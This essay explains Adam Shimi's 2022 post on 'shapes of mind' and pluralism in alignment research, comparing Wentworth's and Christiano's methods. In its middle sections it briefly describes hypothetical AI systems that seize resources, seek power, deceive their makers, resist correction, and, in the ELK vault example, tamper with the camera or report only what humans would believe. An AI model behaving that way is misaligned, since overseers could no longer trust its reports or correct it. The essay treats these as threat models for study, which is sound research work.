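# Adam Shimi's "Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment"

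## The post and the work it came from

*Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment* is an essay by Adam Shimi, a computer scientist who worked at the London company Conjecture in 2022. Shimi published it on 13 August 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where AI alignment researchers post much of their work. Shimi argued that researchers differ in the evidence they can uncover, and that alignment needs several kinds of researcher because its evidence is scattered. The post takes about two minutes to read, but it relies heavily on longer pieces Shimi had already written, some of which a newcomer needs to read first.

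### Alignment and its conceptual side

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. In a common example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone instructs a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine may understand that its owners do not want it to seize the world's resources to make them, and do so anyway, because it can understand a wish without acting on it.

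Conceptual alignment research is one part of the work on this problem. When a reader of Shimi's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) asked what "conceptual" meant, Shimi replied that more and more people were working on alignment, but most of the newcomers ran experiments and pursued empirical questions. Few did conceptual work, which means trying to formulate solutions or clarify the field's main ideas. For example, asking what should count as deception in a machine would be conceptual work, while measuring how often a language model misleads its users would be experimental.

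The division does not depend on how futuristic the technology is. Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic alignment" for work on systems that resemble today's machine learning, but in Shimi's account he was doing mostly conceptual work. The reader had assumed that nobody could do both.

Many people in alignment at the time called the field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that a mature science works within a single paradigm, a shared framework that settles which questions matter and what an answer looks like. Alignment had no such framework, and the reading list for Refine, the three-month incubator for conceptual researchers that Shimi ran at Conjecture, reflected this. Before the first participants arrived, they read five posts by five researchers, each with a different view of what the problem was. Shimi also told would-be researchers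 that they didn't need to master the earlier literature, since the field had "more breadth than depth".

Kuhn saw the lack of a paradigm as a stage that a science leaves behind. Shimi was less sure, and *Levels of Pluralism* (2022) defends pluralism, the pursuit of several lines of research in parallel, as a normal part of successful science. The phrase "pluralistic alignment" can mislead because it also has another use. In a Stanford lecture, it refers to the question of whose values an AI system should follow, given that people's values differ.

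### Shimi and Conjecture

Shimi came to alignment from theoretical computer science, with a doctoral thesis on distributed computing, *On the Power of Rounds*, defended in Toulouse in December 2020. *Characterization and Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates for Asynchronous Message-Passing Models* (Shimi, Hurault and Queinnec, 2021) describes distributed computing as a field in which several processes solve a problem together, mainly by exchanging messages. Messages may arrive late and processes may fail, and the theorist has to prove what the group can still achieve. Shimi later worked as an independent alignment researcher and spent two months on self-directed training in epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. The posts in Shimi's sequence *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist* range in subject from an analogy at the origin of thermodynamics to Michel Foucault.

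Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 and announced it on 8 April in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022). They made it a venture-backed, for-profit company because they expected that selling products would let them expand alignment research quickly. Most of the founders and early staff had come through EleutherAI, a group that had trained large language models. Alongside work on such models, the founders planned research on the history and philosophy of alignment: mapping approaches, translating between them, and revisiting ideas that others had dropped too soon. They wanted the field to become "even more pluralist while still remaining productive".

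The founders put Shimi in charge of hosting independent conceptual researchers and of an associated incubator, and by July Shimi was leading the company's epistemology team. *Methodological Therapy*, which Shimi wrote with Teixeira and Clothiaux, lists the three of them as the team's members in September. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi described the team's task as working out how to tackle alignment, why it is hard, and how to deal with the difficulties.

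In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company's leaders credited the epistemology team with taking on questions that few others asked, but judged that its work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". They judged the rest of the company's research about as severely, so this is little evidence against the epistemology team in particular. But it does mean that in late 2022 even sympathetic colleagues thought Shimi's writing had identified a problem without yet offering a solution.

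### Why alignment is hard to study

In an earlier essay on solving problems before they appear, Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that has not yet appeared, with no patients to examine and no way to run a trial. Shimi thought alignment looked even more hopeless, because the problem was new and the technology that would cause it did not exist.

Shimi described science there as building a model, deriving a prediction and checking it against the world, and engineering as trying the best fix available, watching how it fails and trying again. Both require having the thing itself at hand. Shimi argued that in alignment they lose the guarantees that normally let people use them without much thought, but did not conclude that they are useless, and disowned an earlier draft that had come close to doing so. A researcher who tests a current language model learns about that model, but needs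 a further argument that the lesson will hold for a far more capable successor. Shimi advised gathering methods of producing knowledge from every available field and being explicit about which one is in use.

One of the essay's examples of such borrowing starts from Bostrom's argument that a great many different final goals would reward the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation. No one could test this on machines that did not exist, or say how designers would in practice pick a goal from all the possible ones. Shimi found a parallel in the simplex algorithm, a method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. The algorithm is fast in practice, but theorists can construct inputs on which its running time grows exponentially.

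Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng resolved the mismatch by changing the measure. If T(x) is the running time on input x, worst-case analysis takes the maximum of T(x) over all inputs of a given size. Spielman and Teng added a small random disturbance g to the input and took the maximum over x of the average of T(x + g) over g. They called this smoothed analysis. The simplex algorithm is fast by this measure because a small random change to a bad input usually produces one that the algorithm solves quickly.

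Alex Turner and colleagues had meanwhile studied Bostrom's claim in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent choosing actions step by step. If one takes any goal and shuffles which states of the world it rewards, most of the shuffled versions favour the power-seeking steps that Bostrom described, given certain symmetries in the environment. The goals that do not favour them are the spikes, but here one wants to land on a spike. The argument thus provides knowledge about the shape of the space of goals. Shimi added that neither Bostrom nor Turner had shown that every goal leads to power-seeking, or how people actually sample goals. A critic can object to the second gap, since designers do not choose goals at random and might learn to aim for a spike.

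Shimi returned to the difficulty in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022). The phrase "epistemological vigilance" comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, by way of the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron. It means constantly stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's notions, models and experiments. In an example from sociology, a researcher asks children to sort their play activities into three categories chosen in advance, then treats the results as proof that the categories are real, even though the children had no chance to show otherwise.

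Shimi named six assumptions that other fields can often make and that alignment researchers should keep questioning:

- The problem has limits. A bridge engineer knows roughly what loads to expect, whereas nobody knows how much a future AI system will be able to work out and change. (Distributed computing, Shimi's old field, is one of the few that already handle problems of this sort, since some of its models put no limit on how late a message may be.)
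- Researchers can examine the phenomenon directly.
- They can safely try, fail and try again.
- The way a system could behave now is a good guide to the way it will behave later. Strong optimisation makes improbable states of the world probable, and so upsets such forecasts.
- They can study the phenomenon in isolation. In computer security, attackers have exploited details as remote from the code as a processor's power consumption.
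- The system responds to a push in a straightforward way. A cancer may not: block some of its signalling pathways and it may adapt and use the others.

Trial and error matters most here. Reading about the Apollo programme, Shimi was struck by how often things broke: engines blew up, seams gave way, metal sheets warped. The engineers got people to the Moon and back largely by testing everything and fixing it until it held. With a sufficiently powerful AI system that has the wrong aims, there might be no second attempt. For the same reason, researchers can't solve the lack of direct access by waiting until the systems exist and studying them then.

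All of this is argument by analogy. Shimi granted that earlier writers, including Bostrom, had already made most of the points, and asked readers only to debate the assumptions rather than ignore them. An appendix gave Conjecture's own, stronger position that all six will fail by default. In 2022 there was plainly nothing to examine, but this point weakens with each more capable system that researchers can study. The argument about second attempts depends on how much harm a failure would do, which better access does not reduce. A reader who accepts the whole list learns only that the usual methods need extra care. That summer, Shimi turned to the separate question of who should do the work.

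### The sequence of 2022

Most of the dates below come from LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, the site's index of posts about the company.

- 8 April: Conjecture announces itself.
- 9 April: Shimi publishes *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), on how ideas that look unpromising can still move research forward.
- 15 April: Shimi announces Refine and invites applications.
- 6 June: *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*.
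- 12 July: *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, on two shapes that research can take.
- 20 July: *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which sets out the thinking behind Refine.
- 27 July: *Levels of Pluralism*.
- 29 July: *Unbounded Atomic Optimization*, another attempt to say what makes alignment hard.
- 13 August: *Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment*.
- 22 September: *Methodological Therapy*, the epistemology team's plan for helping established researchers past their bottlenecks.
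- 23 and 24 November: Conjecture reviews its first eight months, and the next day Shimi reports on Refine and rules out a second cohort for the foreseeable future.

Shimi wrote the August post for Refine's first "blog post day", which closed a week of reading, discussion and exercises on epistemology. Shapes of mind had been one of the week's topics. He published the post on LessWrong at 10:01 on Saturday 13 August, and LessWrong's index of Refine posts shows that several participants published within a few minutes of him. In his round-up of the results, posted at 10:23 the same morning, Shimi wrote that the blog post day was "yesterday", so he probably wrote the post on Friday the 12th.

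Shimi claims that people have different "shapes of mind", meaning favoured ways of simplifying a problem that reveal some of its hidden evidence, and that the evidence on alignment is too dispersed for any one trick to reach it all. Most of the post is about shapes of mind, which Shimi traces to a person's education, deep knowledge of particular subjects, and life outside research. Shimi then compares three training programmes. Refine looked for people who think unlike existing conceptual researchers. SERI MATS, a mentorship programme, mainly looked for people who resemble its mentors, while keeping enough variety for useful disagreement. PIBBSS, a fellowship, looked for new kinds of thinker whose usefulness existing researchers could already see. Shimi was glad that the field had all three. Shimi calls the idea of shapes of mind an intuition and explains it carefully, using a few observations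 about how people work and a geometrical picture from *Levels of Pluralism*, but offers no study or data.

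## What a "shape of mind" is

Shimi first describes a shape of mind as a person's way of revealing hidden bits of evidence, and a few lines later as the group of operationalizations, or ways of making a problem concrete, that a person favours. These descriptions differ slightly, because someone could favour a way of looking at a problem that reveals nothing, which would count as a shape of mind only under the second description. The second is more precise and relies on a geometrical picture that Shimi had drawn two weeks earlier.

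### The geometric picture

In this picture, a problem is a space with many dimensions, and pieces of evidence are objects in that space. Shimi does not say what the dimensions stand for, but one can think of each as a way facts about the problem may differ. People are bad at geometry in many dimensions, so they use operationalizations, which are simplified views that keep a few dimensions and drop or blend the rest.

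One of Shimi's examples is classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Newton's, Lagrange's or Hamilton's form. To study a pendulum in Newton's form, a physicist lists the forces on the weight, including the pull of the rod. In Lagrange's form, the physicist needs only the weight's kinetic and potential energy, and the pull of the rod does not appear. This is convenient for working out how long a swing takes, but an engineer who wants to know whether the rod will break needs to know that pull.

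A small example shows the same thing. Suppose three bits of evidence are at (1, 0, 5), (1, 0, −5) and (4, 2, 0). A researcher who keeps only the first two coordinates finds two of them at the same point, (1, 0), and counts two. A researcher who keeps the first and third coordinates counts all three. Both looked carefully, and their counts differ only because they left out different coordinates.

Bits of evidence may also lie in clusters, which Shimi calls veins. A vein can be rich or poor, and a view that suits one vein may hide another. A shape of mind is a cluster of "close" views that one person tends to use. It has to be a cluster because nobody simplifies every problem in exactly the same way.

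Shimi put "close" in quotation marks and gave no way to measure it. Mathematicians can measure how far apart two flat projections are by the angle between their planes, but nobody knows how to compute a similar distance between thinking like a physicist and thinking like a computer scientist. Shimi had admitted in July that applying the model to a real field was a massive task that remained to be done. The picture is therefore useful for distinguishing the terms, but it makes no predictions yet.

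### Where a shape of mind comes from

Education is the most visible of the three influences Shimi names, and the comparison of Wentworth and Christiano below is meant to illustrate it. Shimi thinks most people overlook the influence of life outside research. Someone who grew up where a common assumption about the world made no sense will notice that assumption more easily. Shimi gives no example of this, but it is plausible.

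Shimi means the kind of knowledge that framing exercises are supposed to teach. *Framing Practicum*, a series of these exercises on LessWrong, treats mathematics as a source of useful questions more than of calculations. The hard part is noticing that a tool applies. For instance, someone who has absorbed the idea of a stable equilibrium may look at a steady price and ask what pushes it back after a disturbance. Each post has a challenge for practising this noticing and a bonus exercise for practising what comes after.

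In a footnote, Shimi describes framing exercises as a way to shape one's mind to see the evidence one wants to reach. A shape of mind is therefore at least partly a skill. But training can also make people more alike. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi worried that early mentoring moulds how newcomers see the problem and makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach later.

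### Wentworth and Christiano on the same problem

Shimi gives one worked example, which is a single sentence long. In it, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, tackles problems like a statistical physicist and looks for "True Names". Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tackles them like a theoretical computer scientist, using a method Shimi calls "Building-Breaker". The two researchers' own writings show what these descriptions mean.

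Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In a story about a Soviet factory, planners rewarded the number of nails and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel. A True Name is a mathematical formulation of a concept that still captures the concept when people optimise for it.

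Wentworth's example is a device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers could ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever listener may still learn something from subtler statistics. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is Y = X². The correlation is zero, yet anyone who sees Y knows whether X is zero. The mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is about 0.92 bits. If the designers reduce the mutual information to zero, no listener can learn anything about the secret from the leak.

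A commenter objected that nobody can confirm exactly zero mutual information from a finite sample. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Let u be what one really wants and v the measure one optimises, with the two never differing by more than ε. If a is the best option by v and b the best by u, then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε,

so optimising the measure costs at most 2ε. Goodhart's law does its damage where a measure fits well in familiar conditions and badly elsewhere. This answers the objection about precision, but it does not show that concepts such as "human values" have True Names to find.

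The link to statistical physics is a habit of looking for a few quantities that summarise a system with many parts, as temperature does for a gas. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth described trying this on financial markets. Certain theorems suggest that if nobody can extract free money from a system, it must act as if it had a single set of goals, which would make a market far simpler to reason about. Wentworth looked for those goals but found a result showing that even ideal markets need not have them.

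Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a different routine. He thinks of a training method, then of a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its makers and resists correction. One such story, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method. Christiano expected this to be faster than predicting how real systems behave, and compared it to theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He put the chance of finding a method that survives at 25–50%.

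The stories also have to withstand scrutiny. In one, an AI simulated the world down to its atoms. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because a computer cannot fully simulate a world that contains it. He then replaced the atoms with a coarser but still unfamiliar model, and the difficulty the story had raised came back.

Both researchers have worked on how to get an AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have worked out that these plans do so to predict the video, but people cannot see it by watching.

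The "builder" proposes adding a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions, and training it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The "breaker" replies that two different reporters would pass this training. One is a direct translator, which converts the AI's picture of events into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it answers that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into thinking so.

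The builder next proposes having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that copies the observer will fail in training. But a reporter could copy a more thorough person who checks all hundred. It would pass training and still be wrong about plans too complicated for any person to understand.

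Other proposals also ran into counterexamples. One in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or fake. The counterexample was a reporter that picks at random among the situations consistent with the video.

Christiano and colleagues, though, left open a question that Wentworth would have stopped to work on. They admitted in a footnote that they could not specify what a direct translator should do in general, or even explain why a translation should exist. They continued because they only needed cases where the right answer was obvious. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the forum post that announced the work, one of them wrote of feeling better about the group's definitions when using them to judge a counterexample than when trying to formalize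 them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, mainly study when a translation exists. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. They answer with conditions for a "natural" variable. Roughly, separate parts of the world must be independent given the variable, and each part must be enough to work it out. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, since a thermometer at either end of the box gives the same reading. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorems still hold approximately.

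A breaker would immediately attack the assumption of equal predictions. The vault's AI predicts far better than its owners do, and ARC replied on the forum that this will almost always be so. Even if a translation exists, training may not find it and may produce a human simulator instead. On the other hand, ARC could have kept rejecting proposals for years without learning what makes a translation correct. The two approaches do seem to bring out different evidence, as Shimi claimed. The comparison illustrates the idea well but is a weak test of it, because Shimi chose this pair for its clear contrast, and *Natural Latents* appeared three years after the post and had a second author.

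### Three things it is easy to confuse with

A shape of mind concerns which evidence someone's thinking tends to reach, whereas intelligence is how well they think. Two equally intelligent people could have different shapes of mind, and a brilliant person could have a very ordinary one. Shimi's criteria for Refine partly separated the two by listing resourcefulness separately from access to unusual ideas and frames.

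A research agenda is a choice of what to work on. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a grant evaluator described Wentworth's work as ontology identification, much like everybody else's, but admitted this was a caricature. Ontology identification means finding the things people care about inside an AI's model of the world. ARC's report was largely about this too, so at that level of description, Wentworth and Christiano share an agenda but approach it differently.

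Third, the idea of a shape of mind can be confused with a distinction Shimi drew earlier. *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022) began with the economist David Galenson, who divided artists into those who plan a work fully in advance, such as Picasso, and those who find their aim by trial and error, such as Cézanne. Shimi turned this into a distinction between bodies of research. In a mosaic, every piece fits a simple structure that the researcher had from the start. A palimpsest, named after manuscripts that monks wrote over, is a series of attempts in which each revises or replaces the last.

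Shimi counted Wentworth's work on abstraction as a mosaic and most of Christiano's as a palimpsest, so the two distinctions coincide for this pair, though they need not. Shimi first listed the work of Steve Byrnes, who approaches alignment through neuroscience, as a mosaic. Byrnes objected that he kept rewriting the same ideas with fewer mistakes each time, and Shimi reclassified it as a palimpsest, though Byrnes's neuroscientific way of seeing the problem had not changed.

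In that post Shimi also criticised Galenson for classifying people, arguing that people are too quirky and complex for such categories to generalise. A month later, Shimi classified people by shape of mind. This is a looser category than Galenson's, but the same objection applies, and Shimi did not return to the objection.

### Hard cases

Some thinkers have more than one style. Wentworth's writings draw on economics and information theory as well as physics, and one could call this two or three shapes of mind or a single broad one. Without a measure of how close two styles are, no fact settles which count is right. The count matters little for describing Wentworth, but it would matter to anyone trying to work out how varied a group of researchers is.

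People with the same training may also notice different things. Shimi can explain the difference by what else they know or how they have lived, but it may just be luck. In ARC's vault, the operator and the observer have exactly the same model of the world but still think of different flaws in the camera. So one surprising insight is poor evidence of an unusual shape of mind. It would be better evidence if someone kept noticing the same kind of thing across several problems.

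The hardest case is a newcomer with an odd perspective and no results, and Refine had to deal with it. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* includes a passage from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb about people who work for years with nothing to show for it. Some are eventually vindicated and others never are, and an outsider cannot tell them apart beforehand.

It is fairly easy to see when someone thinks differently, but whether the difference is useful depends on where the evidence lies, which nobody knows yet. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023) similarly argues that every scientific approach leaves out some detail, and that researchers do not know in advance which details they can safely ignore. Established researchers can make an educated guess, as PIBBSS asked them to, but they are likely to guess best about perspectives close to their own.

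A short trial may work better than an interview. ARC's contest let newcomers submit ideas, and ARC could look for counterexamples without judging the person. But the contest was built around ARC's own way of working, so it suited people who could propose a training method. Someone whose insight took another form might have had nothing to submit.

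## The argument for varied researchers, premise by premise

*Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment* contains very little argument for its claim that alignment needs several kinds of researcher, because Shimi chose to explore only how people differ. The rest of the case is in his posts of April and July 2022. What follows is a reconstruction from all of them, since Shimi never laid the argument out in steps:

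1. The evidence that bears on alignment is dispersed.
2. People differ, in a lasting way, in which evidence they reveal.
3. Working from one angle brings diminishing returns.
4. Researchers can combine what they find from different angles.

So the field should support several shapes of mind.

### Is the evidence dispersed?

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose 100 bits of evidence bear on a problem. Researchers using view A can find 40 of them, and researchers using view B can find 25, including 10 that are also available from A. Adding more researchers who use A will never take the total above 40, but adding B can raise it to 40 + 25 − 10 = 55, a gain of 15. Now suppose most of the evidence is available from A, which gives access to 90 bits, including 22 of B's 25. B is as good as before, but adding it raises the total only to 93, a gain of 3.

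Someone could therefore accept all of Shimi's claims about how minds differ and still want more people like the best current researcher. To change their mind, Shimi would need to show that alignment resembles the first case, which he left for future work.

The closest thing to evidence is a survey in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, where Shimi gave a doubt and a benefit for each of seven research programmes. One was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when the truth may lie outside all of its hypotheses. Shimi worried that it did not address how to infer human values, but thought it well suited to the reasoning problem. Another was Andrew Critch's work on how competition might cause a catastrophe. Shimi doubted that competitive pressure was strong enough to cause one, but was glad that someone was thinking about structures as well as individual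 AI systems.

Shimi would not have bet on any current proposal. We would expect this if the evidence were dispersed, with a piece in each programme, but also if all seven had missed a single rich source of evidence. Wentworth hopes for something like such a source. He told AXRP that with a good enough theory of abstraction, people studying agency or optimization would know what to look for and how to tell when they had found it. Many people could then work on the problem independently within one framework.

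In July, Shimi had tried to say in general when variety is worth having, and distinguished four levels at which research can vary.

| Level of pluralism | What varies | When Shimi thought it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The methods, ideas and analogies of one researcher or tradition | The veins are poor, so the bits are dispersed |
| Approach | Lines of attack on one version of the problem | There are several rich veins, dispersed areas, or both |
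| Operationalization | Ways of making the problem concrete | Several are decently productive, even if one is much better |
| Problem | The problem itself | Evidence about another problem bears on the original one |

Shimi expected approach and operationalization pluralism to bring the most benefit.

He also gave examples of success with little variety. Newtonian mechanics has used one approach since the seventeenth century and is good enough to send rockets into space. Comparative linguists reconstruct lost languages, such as the common ancestor of Hindi and English, by treating similarities between languages as inherited and most differences as the result of sound changes. They have kept to this one operationalization, and later evidence has confirmed some of their specific predictions. Shimi deserves credit for including these cases. They mean that the history of science does not support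 variety in general, and that one has to know what kind of problem one is facing.

Shimi's condition for varying operationalizations also applies to shapes of mind, since a shape of mind is a cluster of operationalizations. The condition does not seem quite right, because the value of adding view B depends on how much it shows that view A does not. B could count as decently productive in both of the invented cases, but in the second it adds almost nothing to A.

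In August, Shimi appealed to dispersed evidence instead. This is a better premise, but in July Shimi had made dispersed evidence the condition for individual pluralism, which one research team can practise alone. In Shimi's example, archaeologists reconstructed a human sacrifice in the Maya city of Tikal using burnt bones, chemical isotopes, colonial texts, oral narratives, buildings and images. If one team can do all that, perhaps alignment researchers just need more methods. The case for recruiting different people depends on those people not being able to swap views easily.

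### Do people stay different?

Shimi's July analysis can't settle this, because he left psychology out of it. He wanted to work out the ideal strategy first, so he ignored how hard or confusing researchers find it to keep several approaches going, much as physicists drop details to get at the core of a problem. He admitted that these details might matter too much to leave out, and they do matter for shapes of mind, which are a psychological notion.

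The evidence that people stay different is anecdotal. Shimi took the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura's recollections of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, with whom he formulated the conjecture through which Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimura wrote that Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction", and that he found this difficult to imitate. Shimi's other example is Einstein, whom he considered a lesser mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what known physics already implied. Both stories suggest that a talent for revealing evidence is partly separate from general ability, and Shimura's suggests that it is hard to copy. But stories about two exceptional men are weak evidence about people applying to an incubator.

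Wentworth gave an example on AXRP that points the other way. An apprentice had just written down some mathematics, and Wentworth asked him to sketch the picture in his head that went with it. The apprentice had no such picture. They did some exercises, and within a week or two Wentworth saw a marked improvement. So people can learn at least some habits of thought quickly, though one habit is much less than a whole way of seeing problems.

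In the same interview, Wentworth said that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. They had come to it from "extremely different directions". Wentworth had run into the same obstacles earlier, in biology and economics. He thought most newcomers had not got far enough to see them, and that people's views tended to converge the longer they stayed in the field.

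If that is right, researchers who each find the same direction the most promising should not pursue different ones just to diversify the field's research. But agreeing on a direction doesn't mean they think alike. Wentworth and Christiano had arrived at a common question but were still working on it in very different ways.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when researchers start from very different views. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher settles on a given direction with probability 0.6 if it is right and 0.2 if it is not. One researcher's choice then multiplies the odds that the direction is right by three. Three independent choices multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, but if all three researchers learned the direction from the same mentor, the factor stays close to three. This is a reason to recruit varied newcomers even if they will all end up agreeing.

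The real factor for Wentworth's trio must be lower than 27, because its members were not fully independent. Wentworth had followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He added that many others, including some of MIRI's own employees, had followed its work just as closely without coming to share its views.

### Diminishing returns from one angle

People in the field sometimes ask which alignment researcher they would most like ten copies of. Shimi thought this question left out the value of variety, since nobody is good at revealing every relevant kind of evidence. He had a similar objection to the suggestion that the field should simply look for smarter people, arguing that intelligence helps but the evidence available from one angle starts to run out.

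This must be true eventually, if each view has a ceiling, but the practical question is how soon. In the earlier case, A can show 40 bits and B can show 25. If each researcher has a one in five chance of finding each bit that their view can show, independently of everyone else, the first A researcher will find 8 bits on average. The second will add 6.4 new ones, the third 5.1, the fourth 4.1 and the fifth 3.3. A B researcher who joined instead of a fifth A researcher would add about 3.8. On these numbers, the field should hire four people who use the better view and only then look for someone different.

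Few people did conceptual alignment research in 2022, so diminishing returns may not have set in for every angle. On the other hand, literal copies of one researcher would not search independently. They would tend to find the same bits, so ten of them would do worse than ten different people who shared a view.

A commenter on Shimi's post worried about the quality of the people such a policy would bring in. The commenter warned of the risk in "Do(increase variety)", using notation from the study of causation that distinguishes bringing something about from observing it. Worlds where alignment goes well probably contain many approaches, but perhaps only because many people thought carefully and arrived at different ones. Aiming directly for variety may produce odd approaches from people who gave up careful thinking too early. The commenter admitted to having done this at times.

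In the invented example, if a B researcher chosen for being different has only a one in twenty chance of finding each bit, the field should make eleven A hires before the first B, instead of four. The commenter agreed that there should be places that support new approaches, because working on existing ideas was so much easier, but disagreed about how hard to push for them.

Shimi's post does contain a minimum standard of sorts, since he noted that all the researchers in his survey understood the basic arguments for why alignment is hard. A commenter replied that this was a good start but not enough to decide which ideas to pursue. To the commenter, both a complete solution and a wacky long shot seemed the wrong thing to aim for.

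Shimi also pointed out that many brilliant ideas first looked like garbage. The first commenter suspected that a lot of bad ideas had looked like garbage too, and asked whether the ideas that later proved great had shared any recognisable qualities at the time. Without an answer, a recruiter cannot do much with Shimi's observation.

A reader of *Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment* raised a different concern by comparing the field to investors who encourage many founders because a few will succeed. This approach may suit the investors even when founding a company isn't the best choice for a particular founder. A field that recruits for variety may likewise benefit from bets that are poor choices for the researchers who make them.

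A 2004 simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Shimi did not cite, also gives formal support to the idea of diminishing returns. In it, problem-solvers look for the highest of many random values arranged in a circle. Each solver has a few jump sizes and moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver carries on from where the last one got stuck. Groups of randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than groups of the best individuals, because the best tended to use similar jumps and so got stuck in the same places.

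Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in 2014 as trivial. They assumed that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can make progress. They then compared a large random group, which almost certainly includes the solvers it needs, with what amounts to many copies of the single best solver. Thompson argued that such mathematics could not support claims about real groups of people. The theorem does show that copies of the best researcher are a poor choice if other people can always see a way forward where that researcher can't, but that condition is what Shimi's argument would need to establish.

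### Can researchers combine what they find?

Reaching 55 bits is better than reaching 40 only if somebody can combine the findings. Shimi's best historical evidence on this point comes from the work of Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science.

In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed an electric current through water and got hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other. If the current was splitting water molecules, it was odd that the two gases appeared inches apart. Johann Ritter concluded that water was an element after all, and that each kind of electricity combined with it to make a different gas. Others kept water as a compound and offered three explanations:

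- The current drew one ingredient out of the water around each wire and left an excess of the other.
- Electricity seized one part of each molecule and carried it unseen to the other wire.
- The molecules formed chains between the wires and passed their parts from neighbour to neighbour.

Nobody won, and chemists kept using several systems for decades. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius found the answer. The liquid already contains charged particles, or ions, that react separately at each wire. In Chang's account, Arrhenius drew on three rival systems. Berzelius supplied the idea of charged ions, Faraday weakened the influence of the older electrostatic thinking, and Clausius contributed the idea that molecules break apart by themselves. Chang argued that Arrhenius could not have made the discovery the way he did if one system had held a monopoly.

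The other case concerns atomic weights. Nineteenth-century chemists knew from measurements that 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to make water. If a molecule of water has *a* atoms of hydrogen and *b* of oxygen, then an oxygen atom weighs 8*a*/*b* times as much as a hydrogen atom. The formula HO gives a ratio of 8, and H₂O gives 16. Chemists therefore needed to know either the formula or the relative weights to work out the other.

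Different groups tried to break the circle with different evidence, including the volumes of gases, what an electric current could separate, and which atoms could replace one another in a compound. Each group had to make its own doubtful assumptions. Chemists later used the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, to merge several of the systems, and the resulting formulas agreed well with those from gas volumes. By the 1860s most chemists accepted roughly the formulas in use today.

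These cases support the claim that findings from different angles can be combined, even when the people who produced them disagreed about the basics. But they all come from one science, one century and one book, whose author was arguing for pluralism. Chang's claim about Arrhenius is also hard to check, because it is about what would have happened otherwise.

Chemists took more than eighty years to get from Nicholson and Carlisle to Arrhenius, and about fifty to agree on formulas. Shimi thought alignment researchers might have 5 to 15 years. He accepted that science had historically been too slow for such a deadline, and concluded that people should find ways to speed it up.

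One commenter on that post saw a further difference. Many ideas in history looked like garbage and later solved some important problem, but alignment researchers need ideas that solve this particular one. The commenter expected the methods suited to a fixed problem to differ from those that work when any discovery will do.

Chang's two cases are a partial answer, since the chemists eventually solved the problems they had started with. Shimi came close to the commenter's view in July, when he warned against problem pluralism. He argued that researchers with many problems to choose from will drift towards the easier ones, which is fine for general progress but not for a field that has to solve a specific problem.

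Researchers also need some agreement about what counts as progress to combine their findings, and formal models tend to have that agreement built in. In Hong and Page's model, all the solvers assign the same value to any given position, so each can recognise a good position that another has found.

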